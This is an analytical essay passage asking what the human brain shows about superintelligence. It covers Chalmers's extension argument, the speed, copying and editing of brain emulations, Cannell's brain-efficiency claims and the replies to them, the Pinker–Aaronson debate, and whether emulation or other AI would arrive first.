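The argument that machine minds are possible also depends less on the brain than it used to. When no machine could hold a conversation or solve a new problem, the brain was the main reason to think a physical system could do both. People who define thinking as solving problems can now point to working machines. The brain is still better evidence for abilities machines lack, such as learning a physical trade over several years, because people show that a physical system can have them.

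Language models still depend partly on human brains, because they learned largely from text that people wrote. Their success shows that a machine can acquire many human abilities without copying the neurons behind them. It is weaker evidence that a machine could develop those abilities without human examples, as evolution did.

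## What does the brain show about superintelligence?

The human brain proves that human-level intelligence is possible, but it doesn't prove that superintelligence is, because no brain is superintelligent. Similarly, birds were good evidence that heavier-than-air flight was possible, but nobody could have learned from them whether anything could fly faster than sound.

Arguing from the brain to superintelligence requires two more premises: that human intelligence is well below the highest level physics allows, and that people, or the machines they build, can find a way to a higher level. Differences between people give the first premise a little support. John von Neumann's brain presumably used about as much energy as anyone else's, yet he made major contributions to quantum theory, economics and computing. The most gifted people show only that intelligence can exceed the human average, but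 chess programs show that machines can surpass even the best humans, at least in chess.

### Chalmers's extension premise

Chalmers separates three levels of machine intelligence. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. His emulation argument reaches only the lowest level. To go further he needs the extension premise, which is that once there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades, absent defeaters. He argues for it like this:

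1. If people create AI, they will do so by an extendible method, meaning one that they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems.
2. They will soon be able to extend the method.
3. Extending it will produce AI+.

Steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on step 1. Chalmers points out that some methods of creating intelligence are not extendible. For example, parents create human-level intelligence by having children, but getting better at reproduction would not make their children more intelligent.

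Chalmers thinks emulation has the same problem. Once an emulation behaves like the original person, a more accurate one will be more like that person but no more intelligent. With machine learning, by contrast, engineers can improve the algorithm or train the system for longer. He still thinks emulation could help indirectly, because researchers could study emulated brains, modify them or put them to work on AI research.

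Getting from AI+ to AI++ requires a further assumption, which he calls the proportionality thesis: a more intelligent designer can design a proportionately more intelligent successor. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, 49 generations are enough for a hundredfold increase. If the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the process never gets more than about 21% above where it started. (Both calculations assume a meaningful scale on which to measure intelligence, which Chalmers admits is open to question.)

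Chalmers regards diminishing returns as perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he expects roughly proportionate gains. His evidence is that Alan Turing was only modestly better at design than an average person, yet Turing could design a computer and the average person could design nothing important. This evidence is rather thin, because Turing built on other people's mathematics, and one brilliant designer is a poor guide to what would happen over 49 generations.

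### Running a brain faster

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the economist Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em* (2016) discuss how people could speed up, copy, enlarge or edit an emulation.

Speed looks like a promising route to superintelligence because neurons are slow. Jacob Cannell notes in *Brain Efficiency* (2022) that axons carry signals at up to 100 metres a second, while wires carry them at about half the speed of light, over a million times faster. Hanson assumes that a typical emulated worker would run at about 1,000 times human speed.

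| Speed compared with a person | Time for one subjective year | Time to calculate each 1 ms step | Distance light travels in that time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 millisecond | 300 km |
| 1,000 | 8.8 hours | 1 microsecond | 300 m |
| 1,000,000 | 32 seconds | 1 nanosecond | 30 cm |

At 1,000 times human speed, the computer has one microsecond to update every neuron and deliver any spike due at the next step. A message between two machines in a supercomputer often takes at least that long, mostly because of the hardware at each end of the cable.

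The brain's own delays make this easier. A spike can take 10 ms to travel between distant regions, so an emulation running at a thousand times human speed has 10 microseconds to deliver it, enough for a signal to cover 2 km of optical fibre. A spike between neighbouring neurons may take only a millisecond, so the computer would have to simulate them on the same chip or on chips very close together. A thousandfold speed-up therefore looks very demanding but not impossible. At a million times human speed, the long-distance spike would have to arrive within 10 nanoseconds, enough time to cover only 2 metres of fibre, so the whole machine would have to be about the size of a wardrobe.

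Existing simulations run far slower than 1,000 times the speed of a real brain. The human-scale cerebellum simulation on the K computer would have to run 578,000 times faster to reach that speed.

A fast emulation would also spend much of its time waiting. A day-long experiment would feel almost three years long, and a ten-second answer from an ordinary person would seem to take nearly three hours. Even in a conversation with another fast emulation across the Atlantic, the wait for the first word of a reply would feel almost a minute long.

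How much speed helps depends on the work. A thousandfold speed-up would let a group of mathematicians do a century's thinking in about five weeks. Biologists would gain much less, because they would still have to wait for experiments such as studies of aging in mice.

### Making copies

Training a surgeon takes more than a decade, but copying an emulated surgeon would take roughly a week over a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second, using Sandberg and Bostrom's estimate of 8 petabytes of data. Hanson imagines an economy in which copies of a few hundred exceptionally productive people do most of the work, and a worker can make a short-lived copy to finish an afternoon's task.

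Cannell has a good argument that running many copies of a mind would be easier than speeding one up, at least on current types of chip. He estimates that it takes about 1,000 graphics processors to hold a brain-sized network, and that together they could do enough arithmetic for 1,000 brains. They couldn't run one brain 1,000 times faster, because memory is again the limit, and they would spend most of their time fetching synapse strengths from it. But once a processor has fetched a strength, it can use it for 1,000 copies at once.

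This saving requires all the copies to have the same synapse strengths. Once they learn different things, each copy needs its own strengths and its own memory. A thousand workers that start out identical might therefore cost much more per hour to run for a year than for an afternoon.

Copies would also share the original's blind spots. Suppose 101 people each have a 60% chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If 101 copies of one of these people all make the same errors, the majority will be right only 60% of the time.

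### Do speed and numbers make thinking better?

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge asked in 1993 whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. Presumably it wouldn't. But people, unlike dogs, write down what they learn and build on it, so they can do far more after a thousand years. Many teenagers can now solve quadratic equations, which almost nobody could do in the year 1000, even though their brains are much the same.

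Having more minds work together also helps, though less reliably. In 1999, Garry Kasparov played a game of chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. He won, but only after 62 moves and what he described as an extraordinary effort. The crowd played far better than most of its members could have alone.

Bostrom counts a mind that does everything a person can do, but much faster, as one form of superintelligence, and a large enough and well enough organised group of minds as another. Chalmers's definition excludes speed. They disagree mostly about the word, and Bostrom's usage seems better for practical purposes. An organisation that did a century of mathematics in five weeks would greatly exceed the best human performance in mathematics, even if none of its members was cleverer than von Neumann. But it might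 never find an idea too complicated for any human brain to hold.

### Enlarging and editing

An emulation could in principle grow larger than a human brain. In *Intelligence Unbound* (Blackford and Broderick, 2014), the science-fiction writer Damien Broderick predicts that AI will have effectively limitless memory, since neither the skull nor the birth canal will restrict it.

Storage is easier than connecting extra neurons to the old ones in a useful way, and size alone doesn't seem to add much intelligence. According to Cannell's figures, an elephant has about 250 billion neurons, three times as many as a person. Most of them are outside the cortex, but the long-finned pilot whale has about 37 billion neurons in its cortex, compared with our 20 billion. In humans, Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues (2015) combined 88 studies and found a correlation of 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, so volume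 accounts for only about 6% of the variation in scores.

Evolution produced human intelligence partly by enlarging an ape's brain, which suggests that enlargement can work if the growth follows the right plan. But that plan evolved over millions of years, and each of the enlarged brains developed from an embryo. Nobody knows how to add a billion neurons to an adult's brain in a way that increases intelligence rather than causing epilepsy.

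Editing is more promising because engineers could save a copy of the emulation, change something, test the result and go back to the saved version if it was worse. At 1,000 times human speed, a full day of tests would take 86 seconds, so one machine could try about 1,000 changes a day. If the emulation were conscious, each failed change might also harm it.

The difficulty is knowing what to change. A brain has up to a quadrillion synapses, and random changes would almost always be useless or harmful. Complete recordings would help, but the study of the MOS 6502 chip showed that they aren't enough on their own to understand how a system works. Hanson assumes that emulated people would remain recognisably human because engineers could copy a brain long before they understood it well enough to redesign it.

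If editing an emulation started to produce steady gains, it would be an extendible method in Chalmers's sense. The gains would come from applying to the emulation a science of improving minds that does not yet exist.

### Is the brain already close to the physical limit?

Cannell thinks that people who expect enormous gains beyond human level have underestimated the brain. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had claimed that the brain uses about a million times more energy than the laws of thermodynamics require. If so, engineers who matched the brain could look forward to a million times more computing for the same energy, and an AI that designed its own hardware might get there quickly. Cannell argues that there is much less room:

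1. Erasing one bit at room temperature releases at least 0.02 electronvolts (eV) of heat. A switch that rarely makes errors needs more, up to about 1 eV.
2. A spike arriving at a synapse does roughly the work of one multiplication. Doing this with analogue signals, to a precision of 8 bits, takes about 100,000 charged particles at roughly 0.1 eV each.
3. For all the brain's synapses, that comes to between 0.1 and 1 watt. Sending signals along the axons takes about the same again.
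4. The brain uses about 10 watts for all this, so it is within a factor of ten or so of the minimum.

With the low ends of his ranges, the factor is closer to 50. The result also depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits. In a noisy analogue signal, each extra bit of precision takes about four times as many particles. Researchers have measured close to 5 bits in one brain region, and at 5 bits a synapse would need about a sixty-fourth as many particles as at 8. Cannell answers that synapses vary, and that the few very precise ones account for most of the energy.

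**Energy.** *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply on the same forum, objects that no law of physics requires analogue signals. Multiplying two 8-bit numbers digitally takes at least 0.32 eV in theory, about a twenty-thousandth of Cannell's figure for the analogue version. Moving information has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space, for example, carries its data any distance without using energy.

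Some physicists had already doubted that the brain was near the theoretical minimum. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert expected the machinery that sends a bit along an axon to be very far from it. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel thought it very unlikely that the brain's computation was anywhere near the minimum, citing the nerves that tell a leg to kick, which use far more energy than the message requires.

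Cannell replied that he was talking about conventional computers, which turn the energy of each operation into heat, and conceded that he should have said so more consistently. Machines that recover the energy are possible in theory, but hardly anyone is working on them. His narrower claim may well be right, but it is about engineering and is much less secure than a law of thermodynamics, since a practical superconducting computer could overturn it.

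A computer can draw on a power station, so it can use far more power than a brain, which has to run on what its owner eats. One commenter on *Brain Efficiency* wrote that, similarly, a bird may fly further per calorie than a jet, but the jet can burn far more fuel and crosses the Atlantic much faster.

Cannell estimates that a brain-like machine running 1,000 times faster than a brain would use 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster would use 10 megawatts, which is less than many data centres use. He sees cooling as the obstacle, because a brain-sized machine giving off 10 megawatts of heat would be hotter than the surface of the sun. Engineers could spread the machine out, but its signals would then have to travel further, and even a few metres is too far at that speed.

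Energy is hardly an obstacle to running copies. Cannell thinks graphics processors could run a human-level mind on about 1 kilowatt. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, that costs less than $900 a year, far less than a salary in any rich country. A billion such minds would use more than a quarter of the electricity the world now generates. Energy would therefore eventually limit their number, but long after they had transformed the economy.

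**Algorithms.** An efficient device can run an inefficient program. Cannell's calculation concerns the energy for each operation and says nothing about how many operations it takes to have a good idea. Von Neumann and an average mathematician had similar hardware, but von Neumann got much more out of it. (Cannell doesn't accept him as evidence that brains can differ in productivity by orders of magnitude.)

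The brain's slowness may also have kept evolution from finding some good methods. People can recognise an object in a fraction of a second, which leaves time for only a few dozen steps of about 10 ms each. Cannell sees this as a sign of efficiency. But a commenter on his post pointed out that a programmer with only two steps to calculate a sine would need a huge table of stored answers, while one with 200 steps could use a short formula and almost no memory. A computer can do millions of steps in the time a neuron takes to fire, so it could use methods that no brain can. Cannell replied that fetching data for long chains of steps wastes energy, which is often true but doesn't rule out such methods in general.

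He also argues that the brain's algorithms are efficient, partly on the grounds that artificial networks trained on images develop features like those in the visual cortex. He describes this argument as softer and less quantitative than the one about energy. Vision is also a poor guide to the limits of intelligence, since evolution has been improving eyes for half a billion years and has had very little time to improve mathematical ability.

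Cannell's argument is a good reason to doubt that an AI could quickly make conventional hardware a million times more efficient. It does not show that intelligence has a limit, and Cannell doesn't claim that it does. He thinks that if we knew the brain's remaining secrets, we could train about 1,000 brain-sized minds in roughly a month for $1 million, which would do little to reassure people who worry about superintelligence.

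### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

The psychologist Steven Pinker has a more basic objection, that superintelligence is an incoherent idea. He made it in a 2022 exchange published on the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog as *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!* Pinker accepts that IQ tests measure something real about people, because those who do well on one kind of test tend to do well on others. But he compares an IQ score to an overall pentathlon score. Better swimmers may on average be better fencers, but the score doesn't explain how bodies work, and we can't design an athlete with ten times the score just by imagining one.

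He compares "superintelligence" to Superman's powers. Engineers have built machines that fly and machines that see with X-rays, using a different technology for each, but no single "superpower" exists that they could have scaled up to get both. He thinks intelligence is likewise a collection of mechanisms, and that progress comes from working hard on one problem at a time.

Aaronson answered that an idea is coherent if we would recognise an example of it. He suggested a mind that surpassed von Neumann in understanding and insight by as much as von Neumann surpassed an average person. If Pinker's real claim is that no such mind could exist, Aaronson saw little reason to believe it. The birth canal, the need to move around and a tight energy supply all limited the size of the human brain, and evolution never selected for skill at algebraic number theory.

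Superintelligence is usually defined as performance far beyond the best humans in almost every field. Pinker is right that nobody can get there by extrapolating IQ scores, but the definition doesn't depend on IQ or any single mechanism, so a machine with a thousand separate superhuman skills would satisfy it. Chalmers's argument doesn't need a general measure of intelligence either. It applies to any ability, such as programming, that helps a system build successors with more of that ability, provided that other important abilities improve along with it. Whether they would is an open question, and he thinks the case for improvement is stronger for science than for happiness.

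This also partly answers the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who complained in an article for the IEET, an institute that studies emerging technologies, that Chalmers had refused during a talk to define AI, AI+ and AI++. The published paper defines them, but only by comparison with people and mice, so a sceptic can still ask exactly what is being compared.

Pinker's more practical point is harder to answer. Even driving had turned out to be far harder to automate than he expected, and "everything" includes many tasks like driving. He also recalled 1960s predictions of nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners, which were possible to build but never worth the trouble. Aaronson replied with an imaginary nineteenth-century sceptic who doubts that one device could ever play music, send messages and do sums. The sceptic would have been right that each task was hard, but general-purpose computers now do them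 all.

Since 2022, language models have made Aaronson's position look more plausible. A single model can now write programs, prove theorems and work out the rules of an unfamiliar game, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that every ability needs its own technology. Physical skills still fit Pinker's description fairly well.

### Would emulation or other AI come first?

Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, estimated when a human emulation might arrive. He chose plausible values at random for inputs such as the computing power an emulation needs and the pace of progress in scanning, calculated the resulting arrival date, and repeated this many times. Hanson quotes the results in *Computing Cost Floor Soon*: if emulation ever arrives, it has a 10% chance of arriving before 2040, 25% before 2047, 50% before 2059 and 75% before 2074.

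Sandberg's percentages count only the runs in which emulation arrives. Hanson's main complaint was that Sandberg assumed the cost of computing would stop falling around 2040. Under that assumption, emulation never arrives in runs where it needs more computing power than anyone can afford at the 2040 price. If costs kept falling slowly instead, some of those runs would produce an emulation late in the century. Emulation would then be more likely overall, but its median date would be later.

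The percentages are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them, and nothing since 2014 suggests that they were too pessimistic. Even on Sandberg's figures, emulation had almost no chance of arriving before today's language models.

Bostrom foresaw that AI might arrive before brain emulation, and worried that work on emulation could itself cause this. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a guide to his book, describes the two main routes the book compares as writing intelligent algorithms and replicating a human brain in great detail. People trying to replicate a brain would learn how parts of it work, and might learn enough to build a brain-inspired AI well before they could copy anyone. The journalist Carl Zimmer, in *Can You Live Forever* (2010), similarly thought that we might build computers based on the brain's layout even if we never manage to upload a mind.

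Bostrom thought the worst outcome could be a machine that borrowed the cortex's learning methods without emulating a whole brain. An emulated person would probably start with human values, which Chalmers also gives as a reason to expect smaller risks from emulations than from other AI. A machine that only borrowed the brain's methods could be just as capable but have none of those values. Money spent on emulation in the hope of a safer route to superintelligence might therefore speed up a more dangerous one.

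This worry has mostly not applied so far. Emulation research contributed almost nothing to the AI systems of 2026, so holding it back would not have delayed them much.

Most discoveries about how the brain learns would help AI before they helped brain emulation, so a breakthrough in neuroscience might widen the gap between the two routes. If neuroscientists worked out how the cortex learns so much from so little data, an AI company could try the same learning rule in its own networks within weeks, while anyone building an emulation would still need to scan a whole brain.

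AI could also speed up emulation, for example by making connectomes cheaper to check, though experiments on living tissue would still take time. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* considers the hope that emulations could help people through the arrival of superintelligence, either as a safer kind of advanced AI or by providing many copies of people we trust. To do so, emulations would have to arrive before superintelligence or at about the same time. AI is already so far ahead that this would probably require a long pause in AI development or an unexpectedly early end to its progress. Otherwise, anyone who does emulate a human brain may well do so with the help of superintelligent AI.
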